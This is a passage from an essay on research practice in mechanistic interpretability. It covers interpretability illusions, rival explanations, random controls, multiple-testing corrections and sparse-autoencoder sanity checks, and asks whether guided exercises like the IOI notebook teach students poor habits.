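Sutter and colleagues describe a broader version of the problem, in which the model may use both directions but for unrelated purposes. They trained a patch on Pythia-1b to make the subject's gender control the verb, so that "The man next to the counter" would take "is" and "The woman next to the counter" would take "are". English has no such rule, yet the patch worked well. It used a direction that separates men from women to determine the push along another direction, which controls whether the verb is singular or plural.

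Nobody would believe that explanation, but their second case is much more tempting. When Llama 3.1 8B adds 27 and 64, it plausibly computes a "carry the one" signal. Copying the signal from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Sutter and colleagues trained a two-dimensional patch that did this reliably, and several findings count against it:

- Removing both dimensions lowered the model's accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, when removing random dimensions left it at about 99.1%.
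- The direction that separated sums with a carry from those without was at right angles to the one that changed the answer. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, the two directions could line up.
- The same method could make the "carry" change the answer by amounts other than ten, which has nothing to do with carrying.

The first finding is not decisive, since other parts of the model may have compensated, as the backup name movers do in IOI. The team also used a slightly more flexible search after the standard one had failed to find the carry signal. A student who did the same would therefore be at particular risk. The last finding is the most useful in practice, because anyone can try to produce an effect that should be impossible if the explanation were correct.

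### More than one explanation for the same network

Even without an illusion, the evidence may fit more than one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough for the researchers to list and test every candidate explanation. The networks computed simple logical functions, such as "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. It can be computed as "either, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". These methods use different intermediate steps but always give the same answers.

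Méloux and colleagues found several valid explanations at every level they examined:

- several circuits reproduced the network's behaviour
- a single circuit had several possible interpretations
- several algorithms passed the causal tests for the same network
- a single algorithm matched different parts of the network's activations

An explanation had to pass the usual tests to count, but passing them wasn't enough to identify a single answer, even when the researchers could check every alternative. A student with GPT-2 small can check only a tiny fraction of the alternatives. Language tasks offer more varied inputs, which may rule out more candidate explanations, but larger networks also have many more candidates.

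The tie-breaking problem that Sheng and Fu found is a practical example of this. They compared dense and sparse models that predict the next step of short logical proofs. The models' head overlap was 0.666 when the software broke ties in a fixed order, but only 0.028 when it broke them at random. A student who saw only the first number could reasonably have written that the two models share a mechanism. The overlap in connections between components didn't support this claim either, since it was only 0.163, barely above the 0.155 expected by chance.

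Some of their other claims were better supported. They identified components that the sparse model seemed to need only for proofs that combine several rules. Removing these components lowered accuracy on the combined proofs from 97.5–100% to 29.5–94%, depending on the task, while accuracy on single-rule proofs stayed above 99%. This was a modest claim about the function of one set of components, and the experiment could easily have refuted it. Their claim that the two models share a circuit was more ambitious, and it depended on how the software ordered a list.

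When two explanations both fit, choosing the one with the higher faithfulness score can mislead a student. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) took circuits of equal size that four automatic methods had found for four language tasks, including IOI, and ranked each pair by faithfulness and by how well the circuits reproduced the full model's answers on new prompts. It measured faithfulness by how closely a circuit's output probabilities matched the full model's. Depending on the method, the circuit with the higher faithfulness score was worse at reproducing the model's answers in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs.

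Most of these mistakes did little harm, and following the faithfulness score lowered accuracy by only about one or two percentage points on average. Some disagreement was inevitable because matching probabilities and matching answers are different aims. Some losses were larger in a separate experiment, in which Geng and colleagues made rival circuits by swapping parts of published ones. Of the 2,879 pairs that faithfulness ranked wrongly under resampling, 333 had a loss of at least five points.

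They trace the mistakes to the ablation itself. The components inside a circuit normally receive signals from outside it, and replacing those signals may disturb one circuit more than another. To test this, they restored some of the original signals in 100 wrongly ranked pairs, which corrected the ranking in 96. The search allowed up to 50 attempts per pair, which makes the high success rate less surprising, although each correction also had to work on new prompts. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of outside connections was enough. A slightly higher faithfulness score is therefore a poor reason to discard a rival circuit.

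### When to stop

If several explanations always fit and every known one is incomplete, a student could fairly ask why they should keep testing. Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop causal scrubbing and the IOI circuit, went further in a later comment on Redwood Research's post. He thought nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of a model larger than a toy, or was likely to. He wished the team had never tried, and recommended judging work on model internals by whether it helps with practical tasks.

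He may be right about complete explanations, but most useful questions don't need one, and a student shouldn't wait for one. The sentence about Mary showed that GPT-2 small doesn't simply track the giver, even though nobody can fully explain how the model handles that sentence. Redwood itself held that an interpretability argument, unlike a mathematical proof, can always be overturned by a later one. Such an argument deserves more confidence once it has survived a serious attempt to overturn it.

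This suggests that a student can stop after naming the strongest rival explanation and running an experiment that could have favoured it. The experiment must use a prompt or intervention for which the two explanations predict visibly different results. The student should write down both predictions before running it, because it is easy to decide afterwards that any result fits.

For IOI, the giver rule was a strong rival, and Wang and colleagues' extra sentence could have favoured it. Another rival survives their test. The model might simply avoid whichever name came last. This rule gives "Mary" on the usual prompts and on both versions with an extra sentence, so it would account for the model's remaining preference for Mary. A student could try "When John and Mary went to the store, John, who is older than Mary, gave a drink to":

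| Rule | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Pick the name that appears once | No preference, because both names appear twice |
| Pick the person who is not the giver | Mary |
| Avoid the name that came last | John |

The student should also run a version with "who was in a hurry" in place of "who is older than Mary". All three rules predict "Mary" for this version, so a different answer would mean that the added clause disrupts the model's output for some other reason.

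The result will quite likely fall between the predictions, as it did with the original distractor sentence. The student can then propose a mixture of rules and test it, or stop and report which simple rules failed. Both are better than choosing the nearest rule and calling it confirmed. If the result matches the rival explanation's prediction, the student has a new explanation, which also needs testing against a rival.

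The rule's weakness is that the student has to think of the rival explanation. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* acknowledges the same limitation in a related family of methods, because researchers must choose which hypotheses to test and may miss the real structure if they choose badly. Redwood's team suggested letting an opponent modify an explanation in whatever way would lower its score most. A student can do something similar by giving a colleague the results without the explanation and asking what could have produced them. The colleague will probably think of a better rival than the student would, because they haven't spent a week becoming convinced of the first explanation.

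## Leaving out baselines, random controls and unselected examples

For nearly every result, the method might have produced the same thing even if there were no mechanism to find. Researchers rule this out with comparisons. A baseline is a simpler or standard method that a result must beat to be worth reporting. A random control is the same analysis run on something that should show no effect, such as randomly chosen heads or an untrained model.

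Guided exercises rarely need baselines, random controls or unselected examples, because the student already knows that the effect exists and the notebook shows a clear example of it. A few exercises would have an answer even if the model had learned nothing. An attention head's weights over the tokens always add up to one, so the code for the textbook problem about "The cat sat on the" would find a token with the most attention even in a network with random parameters.

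### Weak comparisons and chosen examples

Nanda's guide for newcomers lists several mistakes of this kind. The most basic is reporting that a technique gets "decent" results without comparing it with what people would otherwise use. For a steering vector, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour, the obvious alternative is changing the model's instructions, and few people need the vector if a sentence of instructions works as well.

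A simplified network can score well even when the units it keeps are chosen at random. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) simplified a small network that recognises handwritten digits by keeping 256 of the 512 units in one layer. The test replaced some of the kept units' values with values from another image, in both the full and the simplified network, and counted how often the two gave the same answer. When each kept unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, keeping the units whose activity varied most scored 99.0%, and keeping 256 at random scored 95.4%. A student who reported 95% without a random control would probably think the result was excellent.

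Baselines can also be too weak to be useful. Suppose two methods are equally good, and each method's score varies across settings with a standard deviation of two points. A student who tries 50 settings for their own method and one for the baseline will report an advantage of about 4.5 points on average, because the best of 50 scores is typically about 2.25 standard deviations above the mean. A fair comparison tries the same number of settings for both methods.

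Hand-picked examples mislead in a similar way. If an explanation fits only 10% of 200 prompts, the student can still fill a write-up with the 20 that fit. Nanda recommends always including some randomly selected examples. Even 20 of these are informative. If all 20 fit, the student can be 95% confident that the explanation fails on less than 14% of prompts.

He also recommends keeping track of which results came before the claim and which came after. A student might notice a bright cell in a heatmap, decide that the model compares the names there, and then cite the same heatmap as evidence. This doesn't test the claim, because the student came up with it to explain that heatmap.

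Nanda says novices overlook the dull explanation that an early layer may matter for every input. A student who sees how much IOI depends on GPT-2 small's first MLP layer could easily write that the layer "processes the names". The student can check this by ablating the same layer on ordinary text unrelated to IOI. If the model's predictions get much worse there too, the layer matters for almost everything the model does.

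### Searching through 144 heads

Students can report selected results without meaning to mislead, because searching many components for large effects is itself a form of selection. Suppose a student ablates each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads on a sample of prompts and calls a head important if an effect that large would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. If no head matters, the student should still expect to find 144 × 0.05, or about seven, important heads. The chance of finding at least one is over 99.9% if the heads vary independently. Testing each head separately at 15 token positions raises the number of tests to 2,160 and the expected number of false positives to 108.

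The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For 144 heads, 5% becomes 0.035%, so an effect has to be about 3.6 standard errors from zero instead of two. This keeps the chance of any false positive below 5%, but it can miss heads with real but modest effects. A less strict method limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported heads that are false positives. At a rate of 5%, a list of 20 heads should contain about one mistake, which is acceptable for a shortlist.

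A student can also let the data set the threshold:

1. Ablate each head on every prompt and store the change in logit difference.
2. Toss a coin for each prompt. On tails, pretend that the other name is correct, which reverses the sign of every head's effect on that prompt.
3. Average the effects for each head again and record the largest average, ignoring its sign.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a thousand times. Report a head only if its real average is larger than 95% of the recorded maximums.

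Each round picks the best of all 144 heads, as the student did, so the threshold already accounts for that selection. The method assumes that an irrelevant head is as likely to help as to hurt on any given prompt.

None of these corrections shows that a head matters much. Ablating almost any head changes the output slightly, and with thousands of prompts even a tiny change will pass a strict threshold. Students still need to compare the size of the effect with something, such as the effects of other heads in the same layers.

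The search also inflates the top head's score. Even if no head matters, the highest of 144 estimates will typically be about 2.6 standard errors above zero. Remeasuring the chosen heads on fresh prompts removes this bias and is the easiest correction to explain.

### Looking at results before the experiment ends

All of this is harder when the search is adaptive, meaning that earlier results determine what the student does next. A common case is checking the score after 100 prompts, then after 500, and stopping when it looks good. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid when the student fixes the sample size in advance and checks the score once. Each extra check gives the student another chance to stop on a lucky fluctuation.

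Asiaee replaces the ordinary interval with a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that all contain the true average at once with 95% probability, however often the researcher looks. For scores between 0 and 1, a simple interval for n tests extends this far on either side of the average:

half-width = √(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

Here δ is the allowed chance of error, 0.05. After 2,000 tests the half-width is 0.030. To allow for a look after every test, the sequence gives the nth look a smaller error allowance:

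δₙ = 6δ / (π²n²)

These allowances add up to δ over any number of looks. The half-width after 2,000 tests becomes 0.070, so being able to look at any time more than doubles the uncertainty.

A second method recovers most of the loss by using how much the scores vary. For each possible value of the true average, a hypothetical gambler bets on every new result at odds that would be fair if that value were correct. At fair odds, the chance of ever multiplying the starting money by 20 is at most 1 in 20, so the researcher rejects any value for which the gambler does so. On IOI in GPT-2 small, where the scores varied little, the interval's half-width after 2,000 tests was about 0.005.

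In the IOI experiments, Asiaee also patched sets of heads and measured recovery, counting anything above 100% as 100%. Thirteen heads recovered 97.2% on average, but a simple baseline of three name movers recovered 96.4%, so the higher figure is little evidence for the full 13-head circuit. The other ten heads may well matter for reasons this test doesn't measure. The comparison also didn't include sets of random heads, so it can't show how much an arbitrary set would recover.

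A student can also adapt the tests by running more of them where an explanation seems to fail. This is good practice, but it makes the average result unrepresentative. Asiaee corrects for this by weighting the results. If an intervention should make up 10% of the tests and the student has chosen it with 40% probability, each of its results gets a weight of one quarter. The student has to fix these probabilities before seeing the next result.

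The intervals protect against early stopping and uneven sampling, but only for one question the student stated in advance. A student who changes the hypothesis after every plot can't easily count the tests, because the count must include those they would have run if the plots had looked different. Testing the hypothesis on fresh prompts solves this more reliably than a formula. Asiaee also acknowledges that a narrow interval can't show whether the score measures the right thing.

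### A random direction that worked as well

Nanda's example comes from unlearning, the attempt to remove specific knowledge from a trained model. *The WMDP Benchmark* introduced 3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, along with an unlearning method called RMU. According to Nanda, the original method supposedly depended on finding a meaningful direction in the model's activations. Follow-up work found that a random vector did just as well, because the method worked by adding a vector so long that it broke the model.

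Nanda doesn't name the follow-up work. The method's developers seem to have reached a similar conclusion themselves, since a copy of their code notes on Ecosyste.ms includes an announcement from April 2024 that they had replaced the method with a simpler one that performed similarly. The simplification was probably the random vector. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) defines RMU as training the model to move its activations on hazardous text towards this target:

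target = c × u

where u is a random direction with a length of one and c sets how far to push. What would have been the control has become the standard method.

A random control can still mislead if it is set up wrongly. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports a test of a related method on the open model Zephyr-7B. With one random vector throughout training, the model's score on the hazardous questions fell from 54.4% to 26.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. With a new random vector at every step, the unlearning failed, because successive updates pushed the activations in conflicting directions. A student who tried only the second version would have wrongly concluded that a random direction doesn't work, even though one works if it is kept fixed.

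*Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) treats RMU's random direction as a weakness, calling the method "direction agnostic". It uses a map of which dimensions are important for the hazardous text to decide where to push the activations. But the new direction consists of independently sampled values of +1 and −1, so any connection to the hazardous text must come from the map. Shuffling the map's values across dimensions would test whether the map helps.

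### Plausible results from untrained networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis of the time found parts of its brain that predicted the emotions in the pictures, because it tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) runs a similar test on BERT, a language model, after randomising all its weights. Several of the network's activation patterns correlated with whether a film review was positive, at the usual 5% significance threshold.

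Correcting for multiple tests removes those correlations. The more serious problem involves probes, simple models trained to read a property from a network's activations. A probe may do far better than guessing because the information was already in the input words. A review containing "wonderful" is probably positive, and random layers don't completely scramble that word. So the fair comparison is with probes trained on random versions of the same network:

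p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks)

If three out of 100 random networks match the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. A student needs at least 20 random networks to get p below 0.05, and at least 239 to reach the threshold after a Bonferroni correction for testing 12 layers.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this test to three properties, with 100 random networks each time:

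| What the probe predicts | Compared with a simple baseline | Compared with random networks |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive (BERT) | Every layer much better than guessing | No layer clearly better |
| Parts of speech (BERT) | High accuracy, best in the middle layers | Only the middle layers clearly better |
| Coordinates of places (Pythia-160M) | Far better than guessing, even before the first layer | Later layers clearly better |

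The film review result shows that this probe was poor evidence that BERT had learned about sentiment. It doesn't prove that BERT had learned nothing about it, and BERT's advantage over the random networks grew in the later layers. The coordinate result is more encouraging. The place names' vectors accounted for about 45% of the variation in location before any layer had processed them. When the vectors were kept but the layers were randomised, the figure fell to about 38% by the last layer. The trained layers raised it slightly from 45%, and their final result was about 25 standard deviations above that of the random layers. The trained layers did improve how the model represented location, but a student who compared the model only with guessing would also have credited them with the information already in the word vectors.

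### Sparse autoencoders against random versions

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's activation as a combination of a few features, chosen from many thousands. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to one readable concept. In the most common check, a language model describes when a feature is active, and a separate language model run uses that description to predict where the feature is active in new text. A high score for these predictions seems to show that the autoencoder has found something the original model learned.

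In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on the ordinary models, on models with randomised weights and on models saved before any training. They also included a control in which each word received new random numbers every time it appeared. For each autoencoder, they scored 100 features picked at random, so they could not choose the most readable ones.

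In the largest model, the scores for trained and randomised networks overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. A random network apparently still gives the same word a recognisable activation, so the autoencoder can learn a feature for "Tuesday" and a language model can describe it accurately. Heap and colleagues then measured how many different words activated each feature. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, while in random models they still responded to only one or a few. The standard score did not reflect this difference between trained and random features.

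The result has limits. The gap between trained and random models was larger in small Pythia models, and earlier work on a one-layer model and on chess games found that trained networks did clearly better. Heap and colleagues also defend autoencoders by arguing that a random network performs a simple computation, preserving the structure of its input, and that the autoencoder may be describing this correctly. This seems fair, but someone who wants to know what a model learned still needs to compare it with a random one.

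Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomised part of the autoencoder. In different versions, they fixed the features' directions at random values, kept the directions close to random starting values, or fixed at random the patterns that activate each feature. Everything else trained normally. These are their headline scores:

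| Test | Fully trained autoencoder | Autoencoder with random parts |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing the activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Matching features to descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Reading concepts from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted edits to the model | 0.72 | 0.73 |

This is a strong reason to distrust the tests, but the word "random" can mislead. Directions that had to stay close to their starting values could still turn by up to about 37 degrees, which leaves considerable room to learn, so the similar scores don't show that training achieves nothing.

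Better autoencoders might help with this problem, since an experiment with artificial data found that their design affects how many features they recover. Korznikov and colleagues mixed 3,200 known features into activations with 100 dimensions and trained four types of autoencoder to recover them. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real data, a type called TopK found 43% of the features and the other three found only 7–9%. When all features were equally common, TopK found 99.9% and the others found almost none. However, Heap's team mostly used TopK autoencoders, so a better design doesn't by itself make the description score informative.

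MIB, a benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, tests how well methods find the features that carry a variable in a proposed algorithm, such as which option in a multiple-choice question is correct. It patches the features each method finds and checks whether the answer changes as the algorithm predicts. Sparse autoencoder features did no better than the ordinary dimensions of the activation vector, which require no autoencoder. The best method was distributed alignment search, which is trained on the variable it is used to find.

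That last comparison is a little unfair to autoencoders, which learn their features without labels. Nanda still recommends them for exploring a strange behaviour when the researcher doesn't know what to look for, and a benchmark of known variables can't measure how useful they are for that. The comparison with ordinary dimensions is harder to dismiss, because those dimensions have no labels either.

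### A minimum set of controls

A student project doesn't need every possible control, but it does need one for each easy way its main claim could be wrong:

| Control | When to use it | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh prompts, after choosing the heads | Always | The search picked a lucky result |
| Twenty randomly selected examples | Always | The explanation fits only the examples on show |
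| The simplest alternative, tuned with equal effort | Always | The extra complexity adds nothing |
| The same ablation on unrelated text | Claims that a component serves one task | The component matters for everything |
| Randomly chosen heads, equal in number and from the same layers | Claims about a set of heads | Any heads there would have done as well |
| A random vector of the same length | Claims about a direction | The size of the push caused the effect |
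| The same network with random weights | Probes and autoencoders | The input or architecture produced the result |

Random heads have to come from the same layers because late heads affect the output more directly than early ones, and a control drawn from the whole model would be too easy to beat. A student can test 100 random sets and use the same formula for p as with the random networks. An untrained network is little use as a control for an IOI circuit because it can't do the task. Its clean and corrupted scores are nearly equal, so the recovery formula divides by almost zero.

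Most of these checks take little work. To try random heads or random vectors, a student only has to rerun existing code with different inputs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests shuffling the labels or randomising a single block of layers, neither of which requires retraining the language model. It exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to suggest hypotheses, and this seems right for students too. They can look at any number of heatmaps without a control, as long as they run one before claiming that a head does something.

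## Whether the exercises cause the habits

None of the five habits does much harm in the exercises themselves. A student who uses one template and no controls will still reach a reasonable account of IOI, because the notebook leads there and Wang and colleagues have already done most of the checking. The habits become costly when nobody knows the answer, and some are then much harder to catch than others:

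| Habit | What would expose it | Could a reader with the student's code do this? |
|---|---|---|
| Expecting a clean circuit | A list of the behaviours the student tried and dropped | No, unless the student kept the list |
| Testing on one template | A rerun on new sentence frames | Yes |
| Treating ablation methods as interchangeable | A rerun with a different replacement | Yes |
| Stopping when an explanation fits | A rival explanation and a prompt that separates the two | Only after thinking of the rival |
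| Leaving out baselines and controls | A rerun with random heads, vectors or weights | Mostly, but the code may not show how many plots the student looked at |

A careful reader can fix a poor choice of template or ablation by rerunning the experiment, which takes an afternoon. Supplying a missing rival explanation is harder because it requires a new idea, and the existing results may not show that anything is missing. Nanda sorts research skills by how quickly practice gives feedback. Exercises mostly train the fast skills, such as writing and debugging experiments, where feedback comes within minutes or hours. Nanda counts noticing that a result doesn't support the claim among the slow skills.

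### The case that exercises are to blame

An exercise causes a habit only if students who skip a check while working through the notebook go on skipping it in their own research, and do so more often than they would have without the notebook.

The notebooks clearly give students little practice at the checks. Course writers pick tasks that have already worked, and the IOI notebook supplies the prompts, the score and the corrupted names. The student never has to choose a template or a reference distribution, so never makes a bad choice and finds out what it costs. ARENA's notebooks provide code with blanks to fill in and tests to run on the result. Most of these students don't get marks, but a passing test sends a similar message, that the work is finished when the output matches. (The tests are there to check the code, which is a perfectly good reason to have them.)

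Nanda says that exploration often trips up newcomers because they feel they should always have a plan, although in his experience working out what is going on often takes more than half of a project. Exercise notebooks could contribute to that expectation because they supply a plan at every step. But Nanda doesn't blame the notebooks, and most schools and jobs also teach people to expect a plan.

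It is much less clear whether students carry the behaviour into research. *Lessons from pendulums* (Descamps, Tobin and colleagues, 2025), which compares three physics lab designs, argues that how people think depends heavily on the situation. In cold weather it seems obvious that gloves keep hands warm, and in a kitchen that they keep hands cool. Likewise, a student who follows instructions without question in a notebook may become suspicious as soon as the question is their own. In that case the exercise would produce the behaviour without leaving a habit.

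### Papers and incentives

Researchers made these mistakes before the exercises existed. Wang's team chose a misleading average and pooled its templates while discovering the IOI circuit, so it can't have learned either mistake from an IOI notebook. Students may copy what they read, and someone whose favourite papers each report one faithfulness score, without saying what replaced the ablated activations, will probably write the same kind of paper.

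The exercise writers adapted their material from research papers, so students may learn a habit from an exercise even if it began in a paper. It is also hard to tell whether students learned a habit from the exercises or from the papers, because nearly everyone who does the IOI exercise also reads about the IOI circuit.

Incentives probably matter too. Nanda tells newcomers that good public work is their best credential, and a student who has only a few weeks to produce it has an obvious reason to stop at the first result that looks good. It is hard to say how strongly mentoring programmes and conferences in this field reward positive results without a count of the projects they turned down. Some incentives also favour more careful work. The programme chairs who handled the IOI paper asked for a more critical discussion of its limitations and fewer overstated claims, and Nanda now thinks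 that finding a circuit is no longer enough for a new contribution.

### Physics students who expect to confirm a formula

Students may also arrive with the habit of looking for confirmation. The best evidence comes from introductory physics. Stein, Smith and Holmes (2018), in *Confirming what we know*, read the lab notes of 107 student groups at three institutions. In the first experiment of the course, the groups tested whether a pendulum's period, the time it takes to swing out and back, depends on how far they pull it to the side. They had the usual formula, in which L is the length and g the acceleration due to gravity:

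T = 2π√(L/g)

The formula for a pendulum's period leaves out the size of the swing because it is an approximation for small swings. Releasing a pendulum from 20° instead of 10° makes the period about 0.6% longer, which careful measurements can detect. The course was meant to teach experimentation, and students were free to conclude that the formula fails.

They compared periods using a statistic that Sundstrom, Fussell and colleagues (2023), in *Instructing nontraditional physics labs*, give as follows for two measurements A and B with uncertainties σ:

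t′ = (A − B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)

A value below 1 means the periods are indistinguishable in the data, a value above 3 means they probably differ, and anything in between is inconclusive. In Stein's study, 40 groups (37%) found distinguishable periods and therefore had evidence against the formula.

About 30% of the groups recorded at least one questionable research practice. The most common type was an unjustified interpretation, such as blaming an unwelcome result on a systematic error without saying what the error was. Three groups deliberately inflated their uncertainties. One group increased its standard errors tenfold because it liked the low values this gave for the statistic. For example, if two periods of a two-second pendulum differ by 0.012 seconds and each has an uncertainty of 0.002 seconds, the statistic is about 4, which is good evidence of a difference. With uncertainties ten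 times as large, it is about 0.4, which is no longer evidence of a difference.

Of the groups with questionable practices, 90% stated at some point that they aimed to confirm the formula. This figure is partly circular, because Stein and colleagues counted a stated aim of proving or disproving the formula as a questionable practice in itself. Their comparison of conclusions is more informative. Groups whose questionable practices favoured the formula obtained similar values of the statistic to groups with no such practices, but were less likely to reject the formula when their data contradicted it. This suggests that the bias affected how they interpreted their measurements rather than the measurements themselves. An interpretability student could likewise draw a biased conclusion from a sound heatmap.

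*How expectations of confirmation influence students' experimentation decisions in introductory labs* (Smith, Stein and Holmes, 2020) followed this up with surveys, interviews and video of individual groups. Students overwhelmingly thought that labs exist to confirm what they have learned, and most of those interviewed had taken earlier labs of that kind. The video suggested that questionable practices were more common than the written notes had shown. These practices occurred even though the instructors had told students that the lab had a different purpose.

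The earlier labs varied in how detailed their instructions were, so Smith and colleagues suspect that the goal of confirming a result does more damage than step-by-step instructions. If the same is true of interpretability exercises, the published answer would be a bigger problem than the ready-made code. But the interviews are weak evidence for this. If almost every student came from confirmation labs, the interviews can't show what students from other labs would have expected.

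Many students expect experiments to confirm known results. *Dynamics of Productive Confirmation Framing in an Introductory Lab* (Descamps, Jeon and colleagues, 2024) cites a large survey in which 66% of students in first-year courses agreed that this is the main purpose of physics experiments. It also cites a separate analysis in which about 46% of students thought agreement with theory was a suitable basis for judging an experiment valid. People who take up interpretability have usually had some science teaching of this kind, so they may already expect a notebook to confirm a known result when they open it.

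### How far the physics evidence reaches

None of this establishes that confirmation labs cause questionable practices. Stein and colleagues found a correlation, and Smith and colleagues call their study exploratory. *Surprise! Shifting students away from model-verifying frames in physics labs* (2018) traces the behaviour of two students to their previous labs, but that explanation relies on assumptions about what those labs were like.

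Expecting a known answer can even help. Descamps and colleagues analyse a group of students whose result disagreed with the one they expected. The students looked for the source of the disagreement and developed new measurements and graphs instead of adjusting the data. A student whose IOI heatmap looks nothing like the published one might do the same.

The behaviour also seems to depend on the teaching. The share of groups with questionable practices differed significantly between two semesters of the same activity at one institution. Stein and colleagues attribute the difference to instruction, although students may only have changed what they wrote down. In Sundstrom's study of one class of 19 students, an instructor moved five of seven groups towards trying to refute an explanation. The expectation is hardly fixed if an hour of teaching can do that, but the students were slower to see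 themselves as able to decide what the evidence meant.

Interpretability students differ from these physics students in ways that could matter. Many are older, already program well and have chosen the subject, and their notebooks usually describe a real finding instead of a formula that breaks down under careful measurement. The physics studies are also mainly relevant to only one of the five habits, stopping when an explanation fits, and give little reason to think that a student will confuse mean and resample ablation.

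### AI assistants

AI coding assistants can't be the original source of the habits, since the IOI team made its mistakes in 2022 without today's assistants. But the assistants could improve some of the habits and worsen others.

In 2025 Nanda found one group of his mentees strikingly better than those of six months earlier, and attributed a good part of the improvement to better language models. He thinks anyone who doesn't use them for research code is making a mistake. But he tells beginners to write the code themselves when learning a new library. If an AI system wrote most of the code for a project, he advises researchers to re-implement the key experiments by hand before writing them up.

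This is good advice for catching bugs, but it won't catch a bad research decision, because a student who chose the wrong reference distribution will carefully re-implement it. To catch that mistake, the student needs to change the experiment. Adding six templates or a hundred sets of random heads used to take an afternoon of coding and may now take a one-sentence request to an assistant, though the student still has to think of asking.

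Stopping too early is the habit that assistants seem most likely to worsen. An assistant asked to explain an IOI heatmap may describe the published circuit whether or not the heatmap supports it, as GPT-5's recital of the "canonical heads" suggests. Because the explanation arrives in seconds and reads well, the student skips the period of confusion in which they might have thought of something else. Nanda warns that language models are bad at giving critical feedback, and suggests presenting the work as somebody else's to get a more honest response. He also suggests asking a model to attack one's argument, but thinks this probably won't work.

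No study published through 2026 appears to have examined whether interpretability students who use AI assistants run fewer checks or consider fewer rival explanations. The assistants could easily strengthen some habits and weaken others, so an average effect over all five would be misleading.

### Why small models are still worth using

Even if exercises encourage these habits, model size is probably not the reason. GPT-2 small takes so little compute that a student can ablate all 144 heads, see a mistake and try again in one session. Nanda suggests aiming for a new plot every few minutes while exploring, and changing approach after two hours without learning anything. That pace is much harder to keep on a model that needs several rented graphics cards, and impossible on a commercial model whose activations students can't see.

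A known answer also helps students catch mistakes. A student whose averaging set makes the duplicate token heads look useless will realise from the paper that something is wrong, and will probably learn more about reference distributions by finding the mistake than from a warning. Without a published answer, the same student would report that the heads don't matter.

Much of the research that exposes the habits used small models too. Méloux and colleagues could check every candidate explanation only because their networks were tiny, and Makelov and colleagues demonstrated misleading patches in GPT-2 small. A student could repeat most of the checks described so far on the same free graphics card used for the original exercise.

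The defence is weaker for a student who does only the exercises. Nanda's own programme starts with at most a month of basics, followed by several throwaway projects of one to five days each, in which nobody supplies the answer. He thinks it is often a good experience to become convinced of an exciting idea once or twice and then find out that it is wrong. An exercise with a solution at the end can't easily provide that experience.

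### A study that could settle the question

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of interpretability students' research habits before and after a course. In physics, by contrast, *Students' views about the nature of experimental physics* (2017) draws on survey responses from more than 7,000 students in 130 lab courses, collected before and after instruction. Students give their own views and those they would expect of an experimental physicist. They also report what mattered for earning a good grade, according to *An epistemology and expectations survey about experimental physics* (2013). Their answers about grades would help show whether students match the published answer because they believe it or because they think the course rewards it.

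A survey alone wouldn't be enough, since students can know that controls matter and still leave them out. A better study would observe what they do:

1. Recruit people who can program but haven't done an interpretability exercise. Ask them to criticise a short, invented write-up that contains all five mistakes. This gives a starting score without requiring them to know the tools.
2. Randomly assign them to one of two notebooks that teach the same methods on the same unpublished behaviour. One supplies the prompts, the ablation and the expected answer. The other leaves these to the student.
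3. Give everyone a new network, built so that it uses different mechanisms for two templates. Record every experiment they run, including the ones they abandon.
4. Have graders who don't know which notebook a student used count the templates, ablations, rival explanations and controls.
5. Repeat the count on the students' own projects several months later.

Using an unpublished behaviour is important because students could otherwise look up the answer or get it from an AI assistant. The study could also help answer whether an experiment's result has to be unknown to everyone or only to the students, which Holmes and Wieman (2018) leave open in *Experiences in improving introductory physics labs*. Adding two groups, one given the code but not the answer and one given the answer but not the code, would test Smith's suspicion that the goal matters more than the instructions.

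The main obstacle is finding enough students. If 50% of those with the open notebook ran a random control, compared with 30% of those with the usual one, detecting that difference with 80% probability at the usual 5% significance threshold would take about 90 students in each group. Students also drop out; in one class described in the 2013 survey paper, only 52 of 117 completed both rounds. At that rate, a two-group study would have to start with about 400 students.

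The follow-up would be harder still. *Teaching Critical Thinking* (2015) tracked physics students into the next year's lab course, which only about a third of them took. Students who continue into research are probably more committed, so the researchers would need to check whether the two notebook groups lost different kinds of students. If both groups then made the same mistakes in their own projects, supplying the answer and the choices would be an unlikely cause, and the papers students read or their earlier schooling would be more likely ones.

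## Designing exercises that teach students to test their explanations

A teacher can keep the IOI task and still make students practise the missing checks. GPT-2 small takes little compute to run, and the published circuit helps students catch bugs. But students need to make more of the decisions themselves. At present they may not even have to look for the important heads. For example, arena-in-12-weeks lists the numbers of the heads that patching should pick out. A better exercise would supply working code for patching and ablation, and let the student choose the prompts and replacement activations and draw the conclusion.

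### A redesigned IOI exercise

This version suits someone who has finished the usual notebook. The times are rough estimates and add up to ten and a half hours.

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| 1. Write predictions | 30 minutes |
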